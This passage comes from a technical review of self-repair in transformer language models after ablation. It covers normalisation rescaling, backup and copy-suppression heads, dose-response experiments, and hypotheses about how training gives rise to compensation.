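Repair can also occur when no component changes its output, because the final normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the whole residual stream. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes this as a zero-sum dynamic in which a component that grows reduces the weight of all the others, and ablating it amplifies those that remain.

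Rushing and Nanda work out the size of this effect for the simplest case, a head in the last block of a model such as Pythia-1B, where only the final normalisation can respond. Let *S* be the divisor on the clean run and *S′* the divisor after the ablation. The ablation changes the undivided sum by the difference between the head's new and old outputs. Dividing the new sum by *S′* instead of *S* multiplies both the original logit and the change in the head's direct effect by *S*/*S′*. Subtracting the original logit gives

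$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

The first term is the amplification of the existing logit. The second is the loss of the head's own contribution, also slightly amplified.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, ablating the head removes a direct effect of 0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02, so the divisor has shrunk by about 2%. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, which amounts to 0.29 logits of self-repair with every other component's output unchanged.

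Rearranging the formula shows that the repair equals (*S*/*S′* − 1) times the logit that would remain without rescaling, here 0.02 × 14.5. It depends mainly on the logit's size and only slightly on what the head contributed. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.2 changed the divisor by the same amount, the repair would also be about 0.30 logits, and the correct token's logit would end up 0.10 higher than on the clean run. Rushing and Nanda saw this kind of overcorrection when they zero-ablated a head in the last block of Pythia-160M, where only the normalisation could have caused it.

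The divisor usually shrinks because of how the lengths of vectors add up. If *z* is the residual stream and *u* is the change that an intervention makes to it, then

$$|z+u|^2=|z|^2+2\,z\cdot u+|u|^2$$

Components that predict the same token tend to write in similar directions. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the residual stream, removing it shortens the stream. Zero ablation usually shortens the stream even when the head's output is unrelated to everything else, because that output has some length. Resample ablation replaces the output with one from another input, which restores some of the length but is unlikely to point in the same direction.

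Measurements on one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M are consistent with this. Among the 2% of tokens with the highest direct effects, zero ablation shrank the divisor on all of them, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. The differences between the methods vary by head. For one of the heads that Rushing and Nanda tested in GPT-2 small, all three ablations changed the divisor by similar amounts.

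Models also normalise the input to every layer, so an ablation could make later heads look more active just by rescaling their inputs. Gong and colleagues checked this by repeating their ablations with the normalisation divisors fixed at their values from the run without ablation. In the name-prediction task, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, while the average change for the other heads went from an increase to a decrease. Rescaling therefore adds to the backup heads' response but doesn't cause it.

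### Thirty per cent or less than five?

Rushing and Nanda put normalisation's contribution to self-repair at around 30%, whereas Ahmad and colleagues report a maximum of 4.5%. The two figures come from different interventions and are percentages of different quantities.

Rushing and Nanda calculated their figure on the tokens where each head had its highest direct effects. They took the total self-repair, subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the remainder to normalisation. They then divided this remainder by the ablated head's direct effect, which gave an average of about 30% across many layers of most models. The paper's summary describes this as a share of the self-repair, but it is a share of the head's original direct effect.

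The 30% average also depends on Rushing and Nanda's choice to count values below 0% as 0% and values above 100% as 100%. Repair by normalisation scales with the whole logit, so on many tokens it exceeds the head's direct effect, sometimes by a large factor. Rushing and Nanda point out that the average could partly mean that normalisation gives back more than the head contributed on 30% of tokens. They treat the number as a sign that the effect exists and isn't trivial, not as a measurement of its size.

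Ahmad and colleagues studied models that judge whether a statement is true or false. They took one or two neurons that contribute much to the verdict and shifted their activity towards its value on the opposite statement, rather than deleting the neurons. In the strongest settings, they shifted it well past that value. Then they measured how much a later neuron's contribution changed. If only the divisor had changed, a contribution *E* would become *gE*, where *g* is the clean divisor over the new one, and the change would be (*g* − 1)*E*.

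The team compared this prediction with the actual change for one neuron in each of three models: a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen. Rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change, and in half of the comparisons it would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. The contributions also switched from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it, which rescaling can't cause because it only multiplies them by a positive number.

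The choice of intervention matters because the last term in the formula for the stream's length, $|u|^2$, grows with the square of the size of the change *u*. Ahmad and colleagues push a neuron past its opposite value, which makes *u* large, and beyond some point the stream gets longer instead of shorter. In the Qwen model, the strongest setting made the stream about 12% longer on true statements, so the normalisation reduced every contribution and worked against repair. Ahmad and colleagues say that deletion tends to shrink the stream, and that their result doesn't carry over to deletion.

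The effect of normalisation also depends on the quantity being measured. Rushing and Nanda track the correct token's logit relative to the average token, which can be 10 logits or more. A margin between two plausible answers is usually much smaller, so normalisation adds less to it. With the same ratio of 1.02, a logit of 15 gains 0.30, but a margin of 2.57, like the one in GPT-2 small, gains only about 0.05. Ahmad and colleagues consider only a single neuron's share of such a margin. Their figure of 4.5% is good evidence that rescaling did not create the responses they saw, but it is not an upper limit on what normalisation can restore after an ablation.

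### Adding up the repair

The studies so far each measure one or two of the four sources. Gupta and colleagues account for the whole difference between the damage to a group of heads and the damage to the output. They use the name-prediction task and the margin between the two names. For each prompt, they split the model's heads and MLP layers into three groups: the ablated heads, the copy-suppression heads, and everything else. The accounting is then

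$$H=D-R-B-N$$

where

- *H*, the harm, is how far the margin falls;
- *D*, the deficit, is what the ablated heads no longer contribute;
- *R*, the release, is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract;
- *B*, the backup response, is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers;
- *N* is the change due to the final normalisation.

The identity holds because the margin is a sum. Gupta and colleagues calculate every contribution, before and after the ablation, with the clean run's divisor. Any effect of the new divisor therefore falls in *N* and can't inflate the other terms, as it could in Gong and colleagues' breakdown. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the GPT-2 family, the terms matched the measured margin to within 0.004 logits.

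To choose which heads to ablate, the team scored each head's attention. On each prompt, a head got half a point if it attended most strongly from the end of the sentence to the right name and the model's top prediction was that name. It got another half point if it attended most strongly from the second mention of the repeated name to the first. Heads that averaged at least 0.1 counted as retrieval heads, and the team ranked them by their direct contribution to the margin. They identified the copy-suppression heads with a version of the weight tests used on L10H7 and did not ablate them. They then zeroed the outputs of the top-ranked retrieval heads at every position, ablating more heads at each step, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts.

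With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. The table's value for normalisation is the remainder after subtracting the other two values.

| Source of repair | Logits | Share of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Backup response | 0.51 | 53% |
| Suppression released | 0.32 | 33% |
| Final normalisation | 0.14 | 14% |
| Total | 0.97 | 100% |

Excluding normalisation, the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 XL account for 0.32 of the 0.83 logits of repair, or 39%, by subtracting less after the ablation. The share is the same in GPT-2 small, but the exact match is a coincidence, because the share depends on how many heads the researchers ablate. On the clean run, the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 XL subtract only 0.41 logits in total, about 9% of the margin. That is the most they can contribute by subtracting less, and ablating ten heads already produces more than three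 quarters of it.

The backup response has no such limit and became more important as more heads were ablated. With twenty or more heads ablated, it was at least twice as large as the release. Normalisation never restored more than 0.21 logits, and beyond about 140 ablated heads it slightly increased the harm. The same three terms also closed the gap in Llama 3.1 8B, though their proportions change considerably with model size.

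The backup response in this accounting covers more than the eight backup heads of GPT-2 small. It also includes every MLP layer and retrieval heads that the team left intact. If an MLP neuron cancels less of the right name's score after the ablation, the change counts towards *B*, but the same change in an attention head may count towards *R*. *B* is also a net figure, so the 0.51 logits could be the sum of much larger increases and decreases. It doesn't show how much of the repair came from components that began to raise the right name's score and how much came from components that lowered it less than before.

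## Do spare components switch on, or does existing opposition relax?

An ablation shows how much a later component's contribution to the right answer rises, but the same rise can happen in two ways. A neuron can restore one logit either by no longer opposing the right answer, so that its contribution goes from −1 to 0, or by starting to support it, so that its contribution goes from 0 to 1.

Researchers disagree about which mechanism is typical. Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads in GPT-2 small as dormant components that ablation activates. Ahmad and colleagues argue that ablation only releases a response already active in the intact model, so nothing new switches on.

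### A toy model with two solutions

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of two components. The first copies an input *u*, so its output is *x* = *u*. The second adds an amount *f* that may depend on both the first component's output and the input:

$$y=x+f(x,u)$$

Ablating the first component sets *x* to 0. Two simple choices of *f* leave the output *y* unchanged:

$$f=-x\quad\text{(erasure)}\qquad\qquad f=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }x=u\\u&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\quad\text{(self-repair)}$$

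When *u* = 1, under erasure the second component contributes −1 on the clean run and 0 after the ablation, so the output is 0 both times. With the other function, it contributes 0 on the clean run and 1 after the ablation, so the output is 1 both times. McGrath and colleagues use "self-repair" only for the function that switches on. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, though, both functions repair the whole loss, because the ablation removes the first component's direct effect of 1 and the output stays the same.

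In the Chinchilla model, the response of the MLP layers resembled erasure, and that of the attention layers resembled the second function. McGrath and colleagues also found that the response was roughly proportional to the loss. This doesn't favour steady cancellation over a switch, because they compared complete ablations on different prompts, and the switching function would give the same result. It supplies exactly *u* whenever *x* is missing, so a larger loss always brings a larger response. Distinguishing the two requires removing part of the signal while keeping the prompt the same.

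### Turning the signal down by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues did this in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (a Llama, a Gemma, a Qwen and a Mistral). If a later component switches on at a threshold, its contribution should stay level as the signal weakens and then jump, whereas if it responds in proportion, its contribution should change by the same amount at every step.

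The models judged whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score, or margin, was the average logit of the tokens for the correct verdict minus the average for the wrong one. The team kept only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

Much of the verdict depended on one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Giving these core neurons the activations they have on the partner statement reduced the margin by 53 to 57%.

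The dose sets how much of a core neuron's signal remains. If *a* is the neuron's activation on the current statement and *a′* its activation on the partner, a dose of λ sets the activation to

$$a(\lambda)=\frac{a+a'}{2}+\lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}$$

This is the scale described earlier, where +1 is the clean value, −1 is the partner's value, and 0 means no information about the verdict.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. A dose of 0 sets it to 3 on both. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is a dose of −1.5 on the true statement and +1.5 on the false one. Zeroing this neuron would therefore push the model towards "false" on both statements, damaging the verdict on the true one and strengthening it on the false one, although the researcher meant only to remove the neuron's information.

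To find what a later component contributes at a given dose, the team nested one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core neurons to the dose, let the rest of the model recompute, and record the margin.
2. Run the partner statement with its core neurons at the same dose on their own scale, and note the later component's activation.
3. Return to the first statement, keep the core neurons at the dose, and give the later component the activation from step 2.
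4. Let everything after that component recompute, and subtract the new margin from the one in step 1.

The difference, *E*, is the part of the margin that depends on the later component responding to this statement instead of its opposite. *E* is positive when the component supports the correct verdict and negative when it opposes that verdict. The core neurons' own effect cancels because they have the same dose in both margins. Unlike a direct effect, *E* also includes the effects of still later components responding to this one.

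Ahmad and colleagues propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here *own* is the contribution at dose 0, where the core neurons carry no information about the verdict, so it must come from elsewhere in the model. The slope γ is the change in the contribution per unit of dose. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core signal weakens. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes part of the signal on and so contributes less as the signal weakens.

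On this account, removing the signal changes a component's contribution from own + γ to own. A counterweight's contribution therefore rises by |γ|, the size of its slope, whatever the value of own.

### How straight are the lines?

The researchers used the weights alone to choose later components that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "fake". Of the 81 that came after the core neurons, 54 were MLP neurons and nearly all the others were parts of attention heads. The researchers fitted each line using the doses +1, 0 and −1, with the same slope for true and false statements but separate intercepts. They then took measurements at two new doses, +½ and −½, and compared them with the lines.

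| Model | Components tested | Reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | R² at the new doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| Total | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | |

An R² of 1 would mean that the lines predicted the new measurements perfectly, and an R² of 0 would mean that they did no better than using each component's average as the prediction.

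The strongest counterweight in Qwen, a neuron in the last layer, behaves much as the relaxation account predicts. It lowers the margin by about 2.9 logits on the clean run and, according to its fitted line, by 1.8 at dose 0, where the signal is gone. It still lowers the margin by 0.5 when the signal is fully inverted, and it starts to support the verdict only when the researchers push the core neurons well past their values on the partner statement. The strongest counterweights in Gemma, Mistral and Llama also weaken at dose 0 but still oppose the verdict.

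The count of 68 is limited evidence, because the test only shows that a slope differs reliably from zero. A component that switches on could also pass this test. For example, if it contributed 0 at dose +1 and 1 at both 0 and −1, its fitted line would have a slope of −0.5. The count also doesn't measure how much the components repair. The 18 slopes in Llama sum to only about 0.1 logits, while the model's average margin is nearly 4.

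The evidence against switches comes from the two new doses. The straight lines typically missed these measurements by 9% of a component's range, so a large jump between +1 and −1 is unlikely. But the responses aren't perfectly straight. A slightly curved line through the same three points predicted the responses at the new doses better, and so did joining neighbouring measurements. Ahmad and colleagues report both results and accept that their test doesn't show that a straight line fits better than other smooth curves. Allowing for the slight curvature changes a typical slope by less than 3%.

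One of Mistral's strongest counterweights, a neuron in layer 31, fits the account poorly. Its fitted line predicted its contribution at the new doses no better than its average did. As the dose fell from +1 to −1, its contribution rose by about 0.5 logits, from −2.0 to −1.5. Over the next two units of dose, it rose by almost 1.8, to +0.2. This is closer to a threshold than to a steady response, but most of the rise occurs at doses where the core neurons are outside their normal range. Most components level off at those doses, and Ahmad and colleagues claim a linear response only between +1 and −1.

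The weights partly predict how strongly a component responds. For each component, the team measured how well the vector a core neuron writes matches the vectors the component reads, compared with 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Components with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that the coupling is part of the trained model and doesn't arise from the intervention. However, the match doesn't predict the slope's sign. It also correlates with the size of a component's clean contribution about as well as with the slope, so it may partly reflect how much the component matters in general.

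### The case for recruitment

The best evidence that components switch on comes from the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which roughly tripled their contribution after ablation of the name-mover heads. The breakdown by Gong and colleagues shows that, as a group, the backup heads already raised the correct name's score slightly on the clean run, so the increase can't have come from the group ceasing to lower that score.

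Their response grew with each name-mover head removed, which is evidence against a single switch that flips once the whole group is gone. But removing up to three heads gives only four data points, and the heads carry unequal shares of the signal, so we can't tell from this result whether the response is proportional.

In another test, on Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues cut only the direct path from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads responded, but the backup heads did not.

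The result rules out the simplest version of relaxation for the backup heads in these models, in which losing the direct signal is enough to release them. It doesn't show that the heads are spare components that switch on. They could respond in proportion to an intermediate component that responds to the retrieval heads. Or they may need both to lose the direct signal and to receive altered input from elsewhere. Keeping the direct input and changing everything else would help distinguish these possibilities.

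The path cut removes one route completely to test whether that route is sufficient, while the dose experiment leaves all routes open to measure how the response grows. A head could therefore fail to respond to the path cut and still respond linearly in the dose experiment.

### Silent components on a straight line

The two accounts conflict less than their wording suggests. In the toy model, a third function also keeps the output constant:

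$$f=u-x$$

Like the switching function, this component contributes 0 on the clean run, when *x* = *u*, and *u* after the ablation, but its response is linear in *x*. In the dose experiment's terms, with *u* = 1, it has own = 1 and γ = −1. The table compares it with the other two functions, using the dose as the value of *x*.

| Second component | Dose +1 (clean) | Dose +½ | Dose 0 (ablated) | Dose −1 |
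|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, −*x* | −1 | −½ | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional backup, *u* − *x* | 0 | ½ | 1 | 2 |
| Switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three contributions rise by 1 when the signal goes from +1 to 0, so an ordinary ablation can't distinguish them. The clean run distinguishes erasure from the other two, but telling the proportional backup from the switch requires a signal between 0 and +1.

The word "oppose" can therefore refer to two different properties. A component may lower the right answer's score on the clean run, which depends on own + γ, or its contribution may fall as the earlier signal grows, which depends only on γ. Erasure has both properties, but the proportional backup has only the second. The backup looks dormant in the intact model but still meets Ahmad and colleagues' definition of a counterweight.

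Their data contain a component close to this case, a neuron in layer 24 of Mistral with an own value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. Its fitted contribution is 0.002 logits on the clean run, 0.095 with the signal removed and 0.188 with the signal inverted. A researcher who saw only the clean run and an ablation could easily describe it as a spare part that had switched on. The fitted values are averages over true and false statements, so the neuron's clean-run contribution may not be near zero for each kind separately.

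### Doses in the name-prediction task

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, using 300 pairs of sentences with the two names swapped. They applied the dose to two of the three name-mover heads, both in layer 9. Ten heads of the known circuit are in later layers, so the change can reach them.

| Heads that the dose can reach | Slope γ | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7, copy suppression | −0.886 | Straight line |
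| Five backup heads | −0.018 to −0.127 | Straight line |
| Third name-mover head | −0.055 | Straight line |
| Two other backup heads | −0.004 and −0.012 | Not reliably different from flat |
| L11H10, copy suppression | −0.035 | Curved |

Seven of the ten heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The test was stricter than the one for the true/false statements because it also excluded heads whose response was more curved than sloped. The lines predicted the responses at the new doses well. Only two of the 40 measurements were more than two standard errors from the line, and both were for L10H7.

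The term "counterweight" is broad enough to include the third name-mover head. On the clean run, this head is one of the main sources of the right name's score, so it is neither inactive nor opposed to the answer. Its slope is negative because it contributes somewhat more when the other two name-mover heads weaken.

The same may be true of the backup heads. Ahmad and colleagues give slopes for the ten heads but not the values of own, so we can't tell from the label "counterweight" whether a head was lowering the right name's score before the intervention. Gong and colleagues' figures suggest that the backup heads, taken together, were not. Ahmad and colleagues describe the reported backup as the release of a coupling that is already active in the clean model. The evidence supports the coupling for the five backup heads with a reliable slope, but it doesn't show that these heads were working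 against the right name in the way that L10H7 does.

The slopes are also small. Across the seven backup heads in the table, they add up to 0.32 logits, whereas Gong and colleagues measured a rise of 1.11 in their eight. The experiments differ in ways that could explain the gap. Gong and colleagues zeroed three name-mover heads, while the dose changed only two. They also counted direct contributions, while *E* includes the reactions of later components. Still, the lines can't yet account for the whole backup response to an ablation.

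The curved response of L11H10 depended on another head, L10H7. When Ahmad and colleagues applied the dose to L10H7 along with the two name-mover heads, L11H10's response became nearly straight, and a linear fit explained 97% of the variance, up from 41%. L11H10 had apparently been receiving much of the signal through L10H7. A similar indirect route could also explain why the backup heads in the Pythia models did not respond to the path cut.

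The weights of GPT-2 small suggest a more direct link. Across the ten heads, the steepness of a head's slope correlated at 0.82 with how strongly the name-mover heads' output can affect its queries. The team found no such relation for keys or values. With only ten heads, this result is suggestive at best, but it fits the earlier evidence that name-mover heads steer the attention of later heads in GPT-2 small. The same may not be true in Pythia.

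The count of seven depends on the procedure. For these figures, the activation substituted into each later head came from the partner sentence's clean run. With the procedure from the true/false experiment, all ten heads had reliable slopes, but the lines predicted the new doses less well. Leaving the clean run out of the fit eliminated the reliable slope in two of the ten heads and produced one in a head that the dose cannot reach.

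### What a straight line leaves open

A linear response from +1 to −1 rules out a component that stays level until the signal is nearly gone and then jumps. It doesn't rule out a component that is inactive on the clean run, and it doesn't show which route the signal takes. So the spare part that Gong and colleagues describe and the standing coupling that Ahmad and colleagues describe could be the same component.

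Even the case against switches holds only for averages, because each point on the lines combines hundreds of prompts. If a component had a threshold on every prompt, and those thresholds were spread evenly over the range of doses, its average response would still be close to a straight line. This possibility matters because self-repair varies a good deal between texts. Plotting a separate line for each prompt would test it.

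In the main experiment, Ahmad and colleagues tested one task and read the verdict at a single position in the text. They acknowledge both limits and leave open whether the result extends to other tasks, especially those where a model writes longer text. They also picked components whose vocabulary was easy to interpret, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies to that selection and not to the models as a whole.

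They also acknowledge that their results don't rule out what they call genuine gating, in which a component has almost no coupling to the core in the intact model and activates only under ablation. Such a component would have to be unresponsive to small changes as well as inactive, so a very small change should distinguish it from a proportional backup. If researchers turned the retrieval heads in a Pythia model down by a tenth, proportional backup heads would already contribute slightly more, while gated heads would not change until the signal had fallen much further.

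## Why would training produce self-repair?

Self-repair protects a language model against ablation, which nobody performs in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues found this surprising, because parameters that provide such protection look wasted. Training also does not directly reward self-repair. It adjusts each weight to improve the model's predictions on the training text, and a response that occurs only after an ablation has no effect on those predictions.

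Part of self-repair comes from the arithmetic of the final normalisation, so it occurs whatever the model has learned, and training doesn't need to reward it. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models had learned self-repair. After finding the normalisation effect, they warned that other cases might also be side effects of putting a model into a state that no input could produce.

The responses of heads and neurons do depend on training. If the coupling that Ahmad and colleagues measured is typical, these responses already occur on the clean run. They then affect predictions on ordinary text, and training could favour them for reasons unrelated to damage. A component that did nothing until an ablation would be harder to explain, and training would probably have had to include some kind of damage to produce it.

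### Dropout

Dropout is the obvious candidate explanation, because it makes a mild form of ablation part of training. At each training step, it sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero, and the rest of the network has to predict without them. If dropout disrupts a head that copies a name, a second head that can do the same would improve the prediction. Wang and colleagues suggested this explanation when they found the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had trained with dropout.

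Self-repair doesn't require dropout, because it occurs in Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind trained without dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers at random. McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the dropout hypothesis. It does for self-repair in general, but dropout could still have strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2.

A forum comment describes a small experiment on this question with GPT-Neo, an openly released model trained without dropout. The commenter gave the model ten random tokens followed by the same ten, so that it could predict the second half by copying the first. Four heads in layer 6 attended to the tokens needed for copying. Ablating one of these heads made the predictions worse, while ablating the other three made them better. But when that one head was already ablated, ablating the other three made the predictions worse. Since all four heads are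 in the same layer, ablating one can't change what the others output, so the difference must arise after layer 6.

The commenter's impression was that compensation still occurs without dropout, but to a lesser extent. The experiment can't establish that compensation is weaker without dropout, because it used one model and one artificial task, with no matching model trained with dropout. The overcorrection in Pythia-410M, which was also trained without dropout, is some evidence against that claim. A proper test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with dropout and one without, and compare their self-repair.

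### Damage during training

McGrath and colleagues suggest that self-repair might be useful during training even if it is useless afterwards. An update that improves most of a model's predictions could occasionally break one of its components. A model that could compensate for the loss would predict better until the component recovered or another replaced it. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is conjecture.

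Some components lose their functions during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the name-prediction task and three others through the training of the Pythia models. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints, or copies of the weights, while training each model. Name-mover heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of text, during or just before the models learned the task. Performance then mostly held steady through the rest of the 300 billion tokens, but some heads came to do their job more weakly or stopped doing it. The overall algorithm stayed the same even when different heads carried it out.

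Natural dropout would require this turnover, but the turnover alone doesn't show that natural dropout occurs. For self-repair to help, a head must fail so quickly that other components have to compensate before their weights adjust. Most of the checkpoints are 1,000 updates (about 2.1 billion tokens) apart, so a gradual transfer of function between heads would look the same as a sudden failure. Cause and effect could also be reversed, with a head able to lose its function because other heads already perform it.

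In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) ablated the same heads at successive checkpoints to study ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They chose heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, and set these heads' query and key weights to zero. Then they checked how well the model's internal vectors still matched people's judgements of whether two uses of a word were related.

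In Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model, one head mattered more early in training and another head in the same layer mattered more later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". In Pythia-410M, ablating the chosen heads did most of its damage in the first twelve of the model's 24 layers. In the final layers, ablating them did no more damage than ablating control heads, except at the checkpoint after 1,000 updates, around when the ability first improved sharply.

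That exception might mean that the later layers learned to make up for these heads only after the heads began to work. But plain redundancy would produce the same result, and the study did not compare what the surviving heads wrote with and without the ablation. The effects in Pythia-410M were also very small.

### A task left undone

The explanation Rushing and Nanda discuss in most detail is the iterative inference hypothesis, which doesn't require any damage during training. The hypothesis is that the residual stream holds a draft of the final answer, and each layer acts to reduce the error that remains. It builds on earlier evidence that the right token's score usually grows over many layers, so a model can still predict fairly well without its last layer.

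In the name-prediction task, the process would go like this:

1. An early component writes a signal that a name needs to be copied.
2. The first head able to do so copies the name, and its output also signals that the job is done.
3. Later heads with the same ability read that signal and do little.

If a researcher ablates the first head, the residual stream still contains the request for the name but not the signal that it has been copied, so a later head copies it. The same thing could happen without ablation, on a prompt where the first head fails to copy the name. The later head would then improve the model's predictions on ordinary text, so training would tend to preserve it.

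If heads signal that a job is done, a head should do less when its own output is already in its input. Rushing and Nanda tested this by recording a head's output and running the model again with that output added to the stream the head reads. One head in layer 21 of GPT-2 medium then contributed less to the correct token, with the drop proportional to how much of its output they added. They call such heads self-repressing. They also found self-reinforcing heads, which contributed more, and heads that showed a mixture of both. The self-repressing heads fit the hypothesis well, but it is less clear why a head would contribute more when its output is already present.

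The backup heads in GPT-2 small provide further evidence, because they move names when given the name-mover heads' input. Both kinds of head therefore seem to respond to the same signal. However, Rushing and Nanda note that giving the backup heads this earlier stream is equivalent to zero-ablating every head and MLP layer in between, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary runs. The backup heads sometimes move names even when nothing is ablated, which is stronger evidence because training would then favor keeping them.

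Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the hypothesis. In their informal observations, models don't seem to repair the loss of heads that attend to the previous token, or of induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. They suggest that these tasks may be so basic that a model has dedicated heads for them. Other tasks may be too complex for several layers to repeat. In the name-prediction circuit, for example, the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. Iterative inference may therefore explain repair only where heads in several layers can do the same job independently.

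The path-cutting experiment on the Pythia models is another difficulty, because it suggests that backup heads don't receive a "done" signal directly from the retrieval heads. The signal could still reach them through an intermediate component, but no one has identified one.

### Layers that correct each other

If later layers revise the output of earlier ones, some of that revision should be visible even when nothing is ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing what neighbouring blocks write to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each block's output tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous block's. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, where 0 means that two vectors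 are unrelated and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Blocks further apart did not show this opposition.

In these models, later layers learn during training to cancel part of what earlier layers write. The published checkpoints of OLMo 7B show no consistent opposition 5% of the way through training. It had begun to appear by 21% and kept growing until the end. This happens without any ablation, so ordinary training can produce it.

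Patrawala and colleagues then changed how much of one block's output the next block received. When they doubled it, the next block opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next block tended to write in the same direction as the missing output, especially in the early layers. This resembles self-repair, though they caution that complete removal puts the model in an unnatural state and that the effect may have a separate cause.

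The correction is selective. Suppose that one block writes an amount δ in some direction, and that the next block responds by writing μδ in the same direction. The residual stream then keeps

$$\delta+\mu\delta=(1+\mu)\,\delta$$

Where neighbouring blocks opposed each other, the values of μ for the directions in which the earlier block wrote most strongly clustered around −1 and 0.5. When μ is −1, the next block cancels everything the earlier one wrote. Ablating the earlier block would then make no lasting difference in that direction, which looks like complete repair. When μ is 0.5, the ablation would remove one and a half times what the block wrote, which is downstream breakage. The same pair of blocks can therefore show repair in one direction and breakage in another. (This is an approximation that holds for small changes, and an ablation may not be small.)

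Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because one layer outputs several possible readings of a token and the next removes the wrong ones. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might output hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only millions. They did not test this idea. If it is right, cancelling part of an earlier layer's output improves ordinary predictions, and some self-repair follows automatically when that layer is ablated.

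The connection to measured self-repair is still loose. The study compared whole vectors and did not track the correct token's score. The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of each model, while Rushing and Nanda found self-repair mainly in later layers. The opposition was also absent from GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads.

Microsoft's Phi was the other family without this kind of correction between layers. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link both absences to dropout, which is part of the design of both GPT-2 and Phi-3. If they are right, dropout discourages at least one kind of correction between layers, whereas the dropout hypothesis is that it encourages repair. The two families differ from the others in many ways, so they are not enough to settle the question.

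### Correcting an overshoot

Gupta and colleagues propose an explanation for only the part of self-repair that comes from copy-suppression heads. They used the logit lens, which reads the model's prediction after each layer as if the model ended there, to measure the right name's lead over the repeated name. In the four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average lead rose above its final value and then fell back. They call this an overshoot and suggest that copy suppression develops to correct it. The repair that these heads provide after an ablation would then be a side effect of that correction.

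To see whether suppression and overshoot develop together, the team examined checkpoints of four Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They used ten checkpoints per model, from 1,000 updates to the end of training at 143,000, and 2,000 new prompts. At each checkpoint they measured the excess,

$$\text{excess}=\max_l \bar{s}_l-\bar{s}_L$$

where $\bar{s}_l$ is the average lead after layer *l* and *L* is the last layer. They also identified the copy-suppression heads afresh each time and measured how much these heads took off the right name's lead on the clean run.

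The two quantities broadly followed each other. They rose together in some periods, levelled off or declined after an earlier rise in others, and in some cases both stayed weak. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that the excess caused the suppression, because Gupta and colleagues observed checkpoints without intervening in training. Stronger retrieval heads, for example, could increase both quantities by raising the lead in the middle of the model and giving the copy-suppression heads more to suppress.

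Part of the association may also follow from how the excess is defined. Suppose the lead reaches 5 logits in the middle of a model and later heads subtract 1, so it ends at 4 and the excess is 1. Without those heads, the lead would have stayed at 5 and the excess would have been 0. Late suppression can therefore create an overshoot by this measure, even if the heads developed for some other reason.

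The overshoot also depends on what the right name is compared with. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the repeated name's logit with the average logit of all other tokens, the right name's average score was highest at the last layer in all six models they tested. Some of the measured fall comes from normalising the stream separately after each layer, so copy suppression can't account for all of it. One could test the hypothesis directly by preventing the copy-suppression heads from developing during training and checking whether the model ends up with too large a lead for the right name.

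Copy suppression may have a more general use. In ordinary text, it stops a model from repeating a word that earlier layers wrongly predict, which could by itself explain why training produces it. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads help Pythia models with the name-prediction task by lowering the repeated name's score, but Gupta and colleagues found that they reduce the correct name's lead. The two teams selected the heads differently, which may explain the disagreement. Copy-suppression heads also appeared at roughly the same stage of training as name-mover heads, so their timing doesn't show which of these uses, if any, led training to produce them.

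### Robustness as a by-product

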